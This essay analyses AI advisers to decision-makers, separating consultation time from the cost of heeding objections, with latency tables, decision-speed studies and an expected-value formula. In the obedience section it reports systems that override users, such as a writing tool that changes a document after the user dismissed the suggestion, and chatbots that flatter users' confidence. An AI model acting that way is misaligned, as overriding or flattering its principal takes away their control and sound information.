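# AI advisers in competition: the time it takes to consult them and the cost of heeding their objections

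## What is the difference between consulting an AI adviser and heeding it?

An AI adviser is an AI system that comments on a person's planned action and leaves the decision to them. Heads of companies and governments can use one to look for flaws in their plans. A common argument against this is that they will fall behind rivals who don't.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company plans to release a new model this afternoon. She gives the adviser the test results and the release plan and asks what she has missed. Within minutes, it answers that the tests left out a type of misuse that could do serious damage, and that she should wait 30 days while her staff check for it. Consulting the adviser takes those few minutes whatever she decides, but heeding it would delay the release by 30 days. If she disagrees with the objection, she can still release the model on schedule.

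People who say that deliberation loses races usually count the minutes and the 30 days as one thing. A few terms keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person or organisation that makes the decision and whom the adviser serves | The chief executive |
| Adviser | An AI system that comments on a planned action but does not decide | The system she asks |
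| Objection | Advice not to take a planned action, or not to take it yet or in that form | "Wait 30 days" |
| Heed / override | To change the action because of an objection / to go ahead unchanged | She waits / she releases today |
| Consultation time | The delay from putting the question to having read and understood the answer, whatever the answer says | A few minutes |
| Cost of heeding | What the principal gives up by dropping, delaying or changing the action | 30 days without the new model on sale |
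| Competitive penalty | Ground lost to rivals, as distinct from a loss that leaves relative position unchanged | Customers who sign with a rival during the 30 days |
| False alarm | An objection to an action that would have done no harm | The model was safe all along |
| Fallback | The best action still open to a principal who heeds an objection | A release to a few trusted customers |
| Decision window | The time within which the action is still worth taking | The weeks before a large customer chooses a supplier |
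| Shared harm | Damage that falls on all competitors, whoever causes it | A disaster that turns the public against every AI company |

Heeding an AI adviser's objection can cost a company money without putting it at a competitive disadvantage. If the chief executive waits 30 days and every rival does too, the company loses a month of sales but doesn't fall behind its rivals.

### When the advice is to wait

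The 30-day delay is a cost of heeding the adviser because the adviser recommended it, though it is easy to mistake for time lost to deliberation. In doubtful cases, the test is whether the delay would have happened even if the adviser had answered "go ahead". Waiting for that answer and reading it would still have taken minutes, but there would have been no 30-day delay.

Some cases are harder to classify. If the adviser asks a question that the chief executive can answer from her desk, the exchange is part of the consultation. If it advises her to run a two-week test before release, that is a "not yet" objection, and the two weeks are part of the cost of heeding it.

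Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) works through the case of a leading AI company's head, whose safety team cannot rule out that the company's latest model is deceptive. Two competitors are rumoured to be close behind and not pausing. The suggested answer offers several options, including a 90-day pause to invest in interpretability (methods for seeing what goes on inside a model), with a decision at the end on whether to resume. Reading that answer takes a few minutes, but choosing the pause would delay the company by 90 days.

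Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The account mentions no AI adviser, but heeding an adviser's objection has the same type of cost, which is what a company gives up by holding back. The delay would be just as long whether the managers took an hour or a month to decide on it. Anthropic has also at many points given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

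A faster adviser shortens the consultation but doesn't reduce the cost of heeding its objections. A system that answered in one second would still recommend the 30 days.

### Why obedience is not enough

An AI that carries out every order also carries out the mistaken ones. Thomson Reuters describes how a gaming company's chief executive bypassed his own lawyers, asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million bonus, followed its plan step by step, and lost in a Delaware court. ChatGPT gave him the help he asked for, but he needed someone to tell him to drop the idea.

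Writers on obedient AI often have a different failure in mind. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), for example, warns of systems that carry out a badly worded goal to the letter. An AI that better understood its principal's intentions would prevent much of that, but it would not have helped in the bonus case, where the intention itself was the problem. The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes up this problem in *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, which assumes that AI systems will reliably follow both the words and the intent of their instructions. Barak still sees danger, partly because people have sometimes averted disaster by disobeying. One of his examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of incoming missiles as a false alarm. Barak doubts that governments would willingly deploy an AI that behaved as Petrov did.

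Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, put the price of obedience into mathematics. In their model a human knows what she wants but sometimes gives an order that does not serve it. A robot sees the order, estimates her preferences from her orders so far, and then either follows the order or does something else. Two quantities describe the robot:

- its obedience, O, the probability that it does what she ordered;
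- its autonomy advantage, Δ, the expected value *to her* of what the robot does, minus the expected value to her of what she ordered.

If O = 1, the robot always takes the ordered action, so Δ = 0 and the robot can never do better than the judgment of the person giving the orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that correctly averages over everything that person's preferences might be never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys. The best possible robot is blindly obedient only if the person always gives the best order.

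That proof assumes the robot has a correct model of the human, and the same paper also covers what happens when it doesn't. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than if it had simply obeyed. If the model includes things that don't matter to her, the robot leans towards obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, designers should make their systems err on the side of obedience.

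An adviser can provide some of the advantage while keeping that caution. Like the disobedient robot, it works out where the order conflicts with the principal's interests, but it then gives her the result and lets her decide. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes systems that go further, such as a robot vacuum that refuses a command, or a writing tool that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. An adviser only makes the suggestion, so if it has overlooked something the principal cares about, she can notice and override it. The calculation of Δ still applies, though. A principal who overrides every objection does exactly what she would have done anyway, so consulting the adviser takes a few minutes and changes nothing. She benefits only if she heeds it at least occasionally. An adviser also guards only against mistakes. A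 principal who understands the harm and wants it will override the adviser, whereas someone like Petrov would have refused the order.

The case for building such advisers also rests on how leaders behave without them. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists the Bay of Pigs, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, Kodak, the Iraq War and Theranos as disasters in which capable people suppressed the critical thinking they knew they needed. These failures were picked in hindsight, so they cannot show how often dissent would have been right. They do suggest that failing to heed criticism was as much a problem as failing to ask for it, since criticism must exist before anyone can suppress it.

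An ordinary chatbot doesn't fill the gap by default either. INSEAD Knowledge points out that some models reinforce a user's confidence instead of testing it, which in a boardroom can lend support to a poor strategy. Forethought, which has drafted rules for how an adviser should challenge its user, put its scenarios to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the scenario about a possibly deceptive model, they mostly produced detailed strategic analysis and rarely asked whether the chief executive was approaching the decision in the right way. The test took a couple of days and one author judged the answers, so the result is only a first impression.

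### The competitive objection

If the chief executive is in a race, a rival releases a comparable model while she waits, takes customers who would have come to her, and spends their money on its next model. She may be able to bear one 30-day delay, but an adviser worth having will object more than once, and ten such delays add up to 300 days in an industry whose leaders are a few months apart. By then she has lost the lead, and companies that never consulted an adviser set the pace. Her caution has not prevented the harm either, because a less worried company released a model with the same flaw. Competitors can foresee this, and even one who believes a warning may go ahead anyway, for reasons that game theorists have made precise in models of races.

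For states, the stakes include defeat in war. The US Department of War (2026) made the objection official policy in a memorandum of 9 January from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. It states that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum calls for the newest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. Heeding an adviser that recommended a 30-day wait would use up all of that time. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate in which one team argued similarly that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk, so an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. The other team agreed that faster development was crucial but disputed whether rapid acceleration would make the country safer or lead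 to escalation.

The Department of War memorandum sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive requirements that are not in statute, and it names testing, certification and authorisations to operate among the blockers. Air University quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in testing and evaluation now count as "operational risks". At each of these steps somebody can say "not yet", and the answer can be slow to come, since a test programme may run for months before it yields one. With human reviewers, then, the wait for an answer and the consequences of a negative one tend to come together, and it is natural to resent them as a single delay. An AI adviser that answers in minutes removes most of the wait, but heeding a "not yet" still holds up the work.

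### Competing while people think

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, stated the worry more generally in 2021. Christiano uses *deliberation* to mean people working out what they want, learning about the world, talking to each other, resolving their disagreements and finding better ways to do all of this. *Competition* covers making money, racing to build infrastructure, political campaigning, advertising and war. Competition rewards people for handing decisions to whichever AI is available first and for adopting whatever ideology spreads best. People who deliberate would hand over a decision only when they trusted the AI's judgment above their own. Christiano expects competition to become faster and more complicated as AI takes it over, and fears that it will derail deliberation, so that people's values end up as a by-product of what it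 took to win.

One answer would be for two rivals to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. Christiano thinks this would be hard, since it would mean halting any economic development that might later give one side an advantage. He proposes instead to separate deliberation from competition. Each side's AI goes on earning money, fighting if it must, and keeping its people safe while they work out what they want. They then tell the AI how to use the influence it has gathered. This requires AI systems that actually serve their principals and compete well enough to protect them. Rivals who talk to each other while they deliberate can also manipulate each other, and Christiano admits he has no clean solution to this.

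Decoupling deals well with the time it takes to consult an adviser, because the chief executive's AI systems can run the business while she consults. It does much less about the 30 days. The adviser objects to the release, which is itself a competitive move, so if she heeds the objection, her side competes less hard for a month, whether humans or AIs do the competing. In Christiano's terms, she has chosen a small pause. A commenter on the proposal added that consultation could still cause delays under decoupling. In a strange enough situation, the AI may not be able to tell what its principal wants and will have to ask, so the human's thinking time will matter again.

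Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about how people reason, questioned whether deliberation should be separated from competition at all. Perhaps deliberation progressed this far only because of competition. On this account, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match a rival's living standards. Without competition, standards might drift as clothing fashions do. Wei Dai guessed that bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value.

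Christiano had already granted part of this, calling competition a useful sanity check because a community that reasons badly normally loses out to one with more accurate views. The disagreement was about the size of the effect. Christiano guessed a loss of 10 per cent from failures that the wisest living people could avoid, perhaps half of which competition could prevent, and another 10 per cent from harder failures that competition would mostly not fix. He saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. Neither side had measurements. The point still matters for advisers, because a principal who never faces a rival may keep heeding false alarms without finding out how much they lose by it. Christiano suggested that careful people look for the places where their choices would lose in open competition, and then decide whether to stand by those choices anyway. An adviser can help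 by including in its objection an estimate of what the principal is likely to lose by heeding it.

Christiano conceded more about speed. Another commenter argued that any process that depends on biological humans would be slow, perhaps too slow to finish before the race to settle space began. Christiano agreed that such deliberation would have to come late. He had been imagining ten years or more, possibly a generation, and now thought this might not be realistic. His concession concerns people settling their values over years, which takes far longer than a chief executive's ten minutes with an adviser. His tentative best guess was that competitors would first make quick agreements among themselves, so that those who wanted decades to think could take them without falling far behind.

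## How much time does consulting an AI adviser take, and when does that time matter?

A chief executive who consults an AI adviser prepares a question, waits for the answer, reads it and, if the matter is serious, discusses it with colleagues. These steps can take time whatever the adviser recommends.

Time spent discussing whether to heed an objection is the hardest to classify. It fits better with consultation time than with the cost of heeding, because the company loses that time even if the decision-maker then overrides the objection. It can look like a cost of heeding because the discussion would not have happened if the adviser had answered "go ahead". Time spent preparing the question also fits better with consultation time, since the decision-maker would not have needed to prepare it without an adviser.

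### How long the model takes

Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, a ranking by a firm that tests AI systems, includes two useful measures of speed. *Time to first answer token* is the number of seconds until the answer starts to arrive, including any time the model spends reasoning beforehand. (A token is a chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.) *Time per task* is the number of minutes a model spends generating text for an average task in the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. A principal with a short question can use the time to first answer token, but the time per task is a better guide if she wants a release plan checked against a folder of test results.

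Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has the highest score on the index. At its highest effort setting, "max", it takes 232 seconds to begin an answer and 44 minutes per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists what is evidently the same model at 198 seconds and 41.5 minutes. The next model in that ranking, apparently OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort, takes 153 seconds to begin and 14 minutes per task. Few models are slower than Fable 5.2 at max, and the fastest, GPT-6 Luna at low effort, takes 0.6 minutes per task.

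Most of the difference comes from how long the user lets the model reason. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives figures at five effort settings for that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Effort setting | Seconds to first answer token | Minutes per task | Intelligence Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.07 | 3.1 | 43 |
| Medium (default) | 5.91 | 6.6 | 52 |
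| High | 36.70 | 8.0 | 55 |
| Extra high | 96.50 | 9.4 | 55 |
| Max | 200.35 | 19.2 | 57 |

Moving from low to medium effort adds about three seconds to the response time and nine points to the index score. Moving from medium to max adds more than three minutes and only five points. The index measures general ability, though, so the five-point gain doesn't show how many more flawed plans a model would catch at max. An adviser might, for example, find a missing safety test at max that it overlooked at medium.

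Asking for a shorter answer saves very little time. Artificial Analysis found that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, took 141 seconds to begin a reply at max effort and 148 seconds to finish one of 500 tokens. Writing the reply took seven seconds, and nearly all the rest of the time went to reasoning.

Office projects take a model longer than single questions because it works through many files and drafts. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) timed models on tasks such as building financial models and board presentations from the material of a project lasting several weeks. GPT-5.5 took 11 minutes per task at its extra-high setting, and Claude Opus 4.8 took about 23. The firm estimated 28.5 minutes for Claude Fable 5, which was unavailable at the time. It based this on 139,000 tokens of output at 91 tokens a second, plus about three minutes of running tools. Across the models, running tools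 took only about 12 per cent of the time.

Faster hardware and software will shorten these waits, but models can also use the extra speed to reason for longer. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the new models generate text up to 30 per cent faster than their predecessors. A fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast, at double the price per token. At best, this mode would cut a 44-minute task to about 18 minutes and raise its cost from about $27 to $53. Yet at max effort, Fable 5.2 starts answering later than Fable 5 did.

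### How long the people take

Preparing the question can be quick if the documents already exist. GPT-6 Astra can take in a million tokens at once, roughly 1,500 A4 pages, so the chief executive can hand over the test results and the release plan as they are. Someone still has to collect the files and decide which ones the adviser may see. Having her staff write a summary instead takes longer, and they may leave out what they have overlooked.

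An adult reads about 240 words a minute, so a 2,000-word answer takes eight or nine minutes to read. Checking it may take longer. For example, if the adviser objects that the tests omit a type of misuse, the reader will want somebody to confirm that they do.

Discussion can take far longer than everything else, because people have to find a time to meet. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, counted the regular operations meetings at eight American computer firms. The four that decided quickly held an average of 2.5 a week, while two of the slower ones held one a week. If meetings are evenly spaced and people discuss an adviser's answer at the next one, the average wait is about a day and a half in the quick firms and three and a half days in a firm with one meeting a week, whereas a model at its slowest setting would finish within an hour.

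The table below combines these times for a quick check and for a thorough review. The model times come from the measurements above, and the human times are assumptions that readers can replace with their own.

| Part | Quick check | Thorough review |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the question | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Model | 15 seconds | 44 minutes |
| Reading | 1 minute (300 words) | 8 minutes (2,000 words) |
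| Discussion | None | 60 minutes |
| Total | Under 4 minutes | About 2 hours 20 minutes |

The thorough review assumes the colleagues are free when the answer arrives. If they aren't, a faster model will hardly help, and the company would save more time by calling the meeting right away.

### How long strategic decisions take

Whether 2 hours 20 minutes is long depends on how long the decision would take anyway. Eisenhardt's study, still a standard source on this, covers the microcomputer industry in 1984 and 1985, when technology and demand were changing so fast that information was often out of date by the time managers had it.

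Eisenhardt and a team of researchers interviewed the chief executive and every immediate subordinate at eight firms with between 50 and 500 employees. At each firm they chose one or two decisions that had high stakes, affected the firm's strategic position and involved as many departments as possible. They asked what had happened and when, then combined the accounts into a timeline. They measured each decision from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting or seeking information, to the firm's commitment to act, so the durations include research, argument and procrastination but not the work of carrying out the decision.

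| Firm (pseudonym) | Decision | Months | Alternatives considered | Counsellor to the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | Whether to form an alliance or go public | 3 | 4 | Two, experienced |
| Forefront | Whether to develop a new product | 2 | 3 | One, experienced |
| Promise | Whether to change strategy | 4 | 3 | One, experienced |
| Triumph | Whether to change strategy | 1.5 | 4 | One, experienced |
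| Triumph | What the next product should be | 1.5 | 2 | The same one |
| Omicron | Whether to change strategy | 12 | 2 | Two, inexperienced |
| Omicron | What the new strategy should be | 6 | 2 | The same two |
| Neutron | Whether to form an alliance | 12 | 2 | None |
| Alpha | Whether to develop an IBM-compatible product | 12 | 2 | None |
| Presidential | Whether to develop a new product | 18 | 2 | None |

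The listed decisions took 1.5 to 4 months at the four fast firms, with an average of 2.4, and 6 to 18 months at the four slow firms, with an average of 12. Eisenhardt gives averages of 2.8 and 14 months, which don't exactly match the listed durations. Even Triumph's six weeks contain about 240 working hours, and one thorough review by an AI adviser would take 1 per cent of them.

Eisenhardt found that managers decided faster when they looked at more information and more options, the opposite of what the earlier literature held. The fast teams tracked current bookings, cash, inventory, engineering schedules and competitors' moves, often daily or weekly. The slow teams had less of this current information, and executives at one of them, Omicron, spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends.

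The fast teams also considered more alternatives, and did so simultaneously. Zap negotiated with several possible partners while it looked into bank loans, venture capital and a stock market listing. When its preferred partner walked away, the president quickly made a deal with the second choice. Presidential explored a single product option for nine months, and when that collapsed, it needed another five months to find a new one. Eisenhardt suggests that people with several options judge them better by comparing them, become less attached to any one, and have a fallback if it fails.

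A consultation can save much more time than it takes if it exposes a bad plan early. At Alpha, the chief executive worked alone on one product idea for most of a year. When he presented it, his entire team objected. If he had asked them in the first month, he might have heard the objection before spending the year on the idea.

Disagreement itself did not slow the firms down. The fast teams tried to reach consensus, and if they failed, the chief executive decided, often together with the vice president responsible. Presidential's executives kept waiting for everyone to agree, which in practice gave each of them a veto. An AI adviser designed to object but leave the decision to the principal is closer to how the fast firms worked than one whose consent the principal needs.

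### Did the counsellors make the difference?

One of Eisenhardt's findings seems to apply directly to AI advisers. Chief executives at the fast firms heard everyone on the top team but relied especially on one or two experienced people, whom Eisenhardt calls counsellors. Zap's counsellors were 46 and 55 and had long careers in the industry. Triumph had nobody suitable, so its new chief executive hired a 55-year-old consultant he had known for about 15 years. Three of the slow firms had no counsellor, and Omicron's two were 32 and 33.

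Eisenhardt proposes that consulting experienced counsellors speeds up decisions. A counsellor can react to ideas quickly, and a nervous chief executive finds it easier to commit after talking to someone who has faced similar choices.

The evidence for this is thin. Eisenhardt defines a counsellor as someone whose advice the chief executive sought in the decision under study. Yet for Promise, a fast firm, the study records strong evidence of this role only from general interviews, not from the story of the decision. For Triumph, also fast, the story of only one of the two decisions provides strong evidence. Omicron, which was slow, has strong evidence of counsellors in both of its decisions. So the chief executive of a slow firm consulted his advisers at least as consistently as those of some fast firms did. The difference between Omicron and the fast firms is the counsellors' experience,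 and the case for experience rests on a comparison with that one firm.

An AI adviser would share some of a counsellor's advantages, because it responds at once and can propose alternatives. But a chief executive may gain confidence from an old colleague partly because she has seen that colleague be right before, and the study doesn't show whether software would have the same effect. A safer conclusion is that four firms made some of the quickest decisions in the sample while regularly taking advice.

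### Does deciding faster help a firm?

The fast firms also did better. In the year after the study, Zap's sales grew by 50 per cent and both Zap and Forefront went public. Among the slow firms, Neutron went bankrupt and Presidential's sales fell by 30 per cent, but Omicron recovered under a new chief executive and Alpha became profitable even though its sales slipped slightly.

Eisenhardt calls this evidence tenuous, since many other things affect a firm's performance. With only eight firms, one unusual case could change the result. Good performance may also have led to fast decisions, rather than the reverse. Sales were already rising at all four fast firms in 1984 and were flat or falling at the slow ones, and managers at a growing firm may find it easier to decide because they have less to fight over. That can't be the whole explanation, because Promise and Triumph were both losing money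 when they made their quick decisions.

In *Strategic Decision Speed and Firm Performance*, Baum and Wally (2003) used a much larger sample of 318 chief executives and found that firms that decided faster later grew and earned more. Because they measured speed before the performance occurred, their study is better evidence than Eisenhardt's against the idea that success simply makes firms decide faster. A third factor, such as an able chief executive, could still cause both fast decisions and good performance.

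Other studies conflict on whether fast decisions help firms. *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) reviews these findings before testing an explanation for the conflict. Judge and Miller found in 1991 that faster decisions went with better performance in fast-moving industries but not in slow-moving ones. Forbes reported in 2005 that new firms that made strategic decisions quickly were less likely to survive. In 2002, Perlow and colleagues described a company caught in a "speed trap", in which each hurried decision led to more hurried decisions until the company went bankrupt.

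Shepherd and colleagues argue that these studies disagree because they paid too little attention to munificence, which is how plentiful resources and opportunities for growth are in a firm's market. A company can usually correct a hasty mistake in a growing market, but a single mistake in a hostile one may put it out of business. They examined one strategic decision in each of 117 British firms, asking some managers how quickly it was made and others how good it was. Munificence changed the relation between speed and quality, and it markedly altered the benefit that earlier writers had expected from speed in fast-changing markets.

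This research supports the competitive objection less than it first appears to. At most it shows that firms that decide in two months tend to beat firms that take a year, and it doesn't compare firms whose decision times differ by only a few hours. A 90-day lead over rivals is about 520 working hours. To lose that lead through consultation time alone, a company would have to run more than 200 thorough reviews, one after another, with all other work stopped.

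### Short decision windows

Some decisions can't wait hours. In missile defence, computer security and trading, the chance to act can pass before anyone has finished reading an answer. A company launching a new computer has months, but it can still wait too long. Gavilan Computer, another microcomputer firm of the period, went bankrupt in 1984 after it lost its technical lead through delays and indecision, and one of its executives said they had missed the window.

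A long-range nuclear missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. By the time satellites have detected it and officers have assessed the warning, a head of state may have ten minutes or less to decide on a response. An adviser that reasons for 232 seconds before answering would use up more than a third of those ten minutes. One that answers in three to six seconds would leave the leader time to read a few sentences but not to check them. Such a decision can also depend on judging whether the warning is genuine, as in Petrov's false alarm in 1983, and an adviser working from the same faulty satellite data might be wrong too.

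In computer security, an intruder who has broken into one machine may reach others within minutes. If a security team waits 44 minutes for a full review before disconnecting the first machine, the intruder may already have reached others. Whether a quick check of under four minutes is fast enough depends on the intruder's speed. Unusually, the action under review is often the cautious one. For example, the adviser may object to disconnecting a hospital's server because patients depend on it, but every minute spent considering the objection gives the attacker more time.

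Trading leaves the least time to consult an adviser. A program that responds to a price change within a thousandth of a second could act more than 2,000 times before even a quick model began its reply, so it cannot consult one between a price change and an order.

In all three fields, people can still consult an adviser before the window opens. A trading firm can ask it to look for flaws in a program's rules and loss limits before the program goes live. A security team can settle in advance which machines it may disconnect without asking anyone. A government can work out in peacetime how far to trust a warning from a single type of sensor. Advice given beforehand covers only the situations someone thought to ask about, so it can't fully replace advice on the case at hand.

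### Many consultations in a row

A short wait can also matter if it recurs often enough. AI agents, which carry out long jobs on their own, work in steps such as editing a file, running a program or sending a message. A company might have an adviser check every step before the agent takes it. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a time to first answer token of 2.27 seconds at low effort for the version released in September 2026. Over a job of 2,000 steps, those waits add up to about 76 minutes, and slower settings add much more.

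| Adviser and effort setting | Seconds per check | Added to a job of 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, low | 2.27 | 76 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 3.07 | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 5.91 | 3 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 200.35 | 4.6 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 231.55 | 5.4 days |

These sums include only the wait for the first token, which is enough if the adviser answers with a single word such as "proceed". With Fable 5.1, a 50-token explanation at every step would add roughly another half hour to the job.

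The effect of 76 minutes of checks depends on how long the job takes without them. If each step takes the agent 20 seconds, the whole job takes about 11 hours, and the checks lengthen it by 11 per cent. Finishing 76 minutes after a rival that doesn't consult an adviser is rarely decisive for one job. But a company that runs such jobs back to back all year would complete about a tenth less work than its rival unless it paid for more agents. This competitive disadvantage falls on the companies that automate the most.

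The company can avoid most of the delay by checking fewer steps. An agent that consults the adviser only before its 20 irreversible steps, such as deleting records or sending money, waits 45 seconds in all. Working out how to sort decisions by urgency and importance is part of designing the adviser.

### A thousand targets in a day

War requires long sequences of decisions, with little time for each. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes the use of Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, in the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab.

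Someone who handled 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one at a time, would have about 86 seconds for each. That is too little time to carefully compare recent images of a building with older ones and look into what it is used for. If the military worked this way, the time for review would likely be a problem.

But a military staff can review many targets at once. It would need 21 reviewers working at any moment, or 63 people in three eight-hour shifts, to give each target half an hour of human attention. Three copies of an AI adviser running at once could keep up even if each took 232 seconds to begin answering. These are small numbers for an organisation the size of the US military. Planners can also check a building before a war starts, because it doesn't move, but they may have only minutes to check a moving missile launcher.

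Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI for what went wrong at Minab, so a lack of time does not seem to be the whole explanation. Each problem would call for a different remedy. An adviser could have helped with the outdated intelligence if it had noticed the information's age and had something newer to compare it with. That check could have taken seconds, while a longer review of the same old information might have changed nothing. If people had already received a warning and ignored it, the consultation had in effect taken place, and they failed to respond to it properly.

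However, it is hard to tell why someone ignored a warning. An officer with hundreds of targets to approve may not have time to read it properly, and a commander who has promised a certain number of strikes may not want to hear it. Extra review time would help the officer more than the commander. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public evidence doesn't show whether either situation arose.

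The software's contribution is also uncertain. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web (June 2026), Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Even if a human approved every target, that would not show how long they looked at each one or whether any warning reached them.

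### Consulting while other work goes on

Consulting an AI adviser delays an action only if the action has to wait for the consultation. Suppose the chief executive plans to release her model this afternoon and her engineers need five more hours to prepare the servers. If she starts the thorough review now, she will have the answer and have discussed it in 2 hours 20 minutes, well before the servers are ready. If she starts it when the engineers finish, it will delay the release by 2 hours 20 minutes.

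In general, if a consultation takes time C and the other work that must come before the action takes time S, the delay from consulting alongside that work is

delay = max(0, C − S).

Consulting an adviser adds no delay if it happens alongside other necessary work and finishes first. Most large decisions leave plenty of time for this. Zap took three months over its alliance while it negotiated with partners and banks, and an adviser could have examined each draft agreement while the lawyers worked on the next one.

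This works only if the information the adviser needs is available early enough. An adviser that reads the plan at nine in the morning can't comment on test results that arrive at two. The chief executive can still ask about everything else at nine and add the results later, so that after the last test the release has to wait only for a quick check.

Work done during the consultation may also be wasted. If the adviser objects and she heeds it, the engineers may have prepared servers for a release that isn't happening. So it makes sense to let reversible work continue during a consultation and hold back anything the company can't undo. Similarly, an AI agent can draft an email or edit a copy of a file while the adviser examines its previous step, provided it waits for clearance before sending the email or replacing the original.

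The model can work in the background, but the principal has to read and discuss its answers herself. At the times assumed above, five thorough reviews a week would take her more than five and a half hours of reading and meetings, even if none of them delayed a release. A rival who consults nobody could spend those hours with customers.

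## How do the two costs compare in a single decision?

A thorough review by an AI adviser takes the chief executive about two and a half hours, and an objection may then delay her launch by 30 days. That delay happens only if the adviser objects, and it may save her from a disaster. A fair comparison has to include how often the adviser objects, how often it is right and how much a disaster would harm her.

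The method for this comparison goes back to Ronald Howard, a founder of the field of decision analysis according to INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026). In a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, Howard imagined a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest price, and asked how much it should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid before bidding. The information is worth the company's expected profit with that knowledge minus its expected profit without it. If the company would make the same bid either way, the information is worth nothing.

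Lecture notes from *ECE 307*, an engineering course at the University of Illinois, give two limits on the value of an expert's advice. It can't be negative, because a person can always ignore the advice, and it can't exceed the value of perfect information. An AI adviser's advice can have negative value, though, because it takes time to get and the person consulting it may heed an objection she should have ignored.

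### Building the formula

Suppose the chief executive would launch her model today if she consulted nobody. The table shows what she ends up with in each case, using invented figures in millions of dollars.

| | The launch would do harm | The launch would be safe |
|---|---|---|
| She launches today | −200 | 50 |
| She heeds an objection | 20 | 20 |

Her gain from a safe launch is G = 50, and her own loss from a harmful one is L = 200. The fallback is the same launch 30 days later, after her staff have fixed any flaw. Each day of delay reduces her gain by 1, so the fallback is worth b = 50 − 30 = 20.

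Heeding the objection leaves her better off by L + b (220) if the launch would have done harm, and worse off by G − b (30) if it would have been safe.

The rest of the formula covers how often each of these happens. Let p be the chance that the launch would do harm and h the share of harmful launches to which the adviser objects. The chance of a correct objection is then p·h. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe launches to which it objects, so the chance of a false alarm is (1 − p)·f. She heeds a share r of all objections. Finally, she pays for the consultation time t at a cost of c per day, even if the adviser has no objection. The value of consulting is

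V = r[p·h·(L + b) − (1 − p)·f·(G − b)] − c·t.

Weather forecasters use nearly the same calculation, called the cost-loss model, to work out what a forecast is worth to someone who can pay for protection against bad weather. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, cites versions of it from 1952 and 1977. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applies it with the same inputs: how often roads ice over, the share of icy occasions the forecast predicts, and its false-alarm rate. For the chief executive, the protection is the 30-day wait, which costs 30. It prevents a loss of 250, the difference between gaining 50 and losing 200.

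The consultation term also has precedents. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013) considers an operator who must decide quickly but could first review more data, such as telemetry from the Space Shuttle. It subtracts the cost of reviewing the data from the benefit of having it. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the cost of delay as the expected value of the best action now minus that of the best action later. Writing this cost as c·t assumes that it grows by the same amount every day. That is reasonable for a product that loses a day's sales with each day of delay, but not for one with a deadline.

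### The launch in numbers

Suppose a launch has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. The adviser objects to 80 per cent of harmful launches and 10 per cent of safe ones, and the chief executive heeds every objection. The consultation takes 2.5 hours.

| Term | Calculation | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Correct objections | 0.1 × 0.8 × 220 | +17.6 |
| False alarms | 0.9 × 0.1 × 30 | −2.7 |
| Consultation time | 1 × 2.5 ÷ 24 | −0.1 |
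| Value of consulting | | 14.8 |

Without the adviser, her expected profit is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25. Consulting it raises this to about 39.8. A perfect adviser that answered instantly would add 22.

Of 100 such launches, ten would do harm, and the adviser objects to eight of them. The other 90 would be safe, and it objects to nine. Those 17 objections delay the company by 510 days in total. The average delay is 5.1 days per launch, about 49 times the 2.5 hours each consultation takes.

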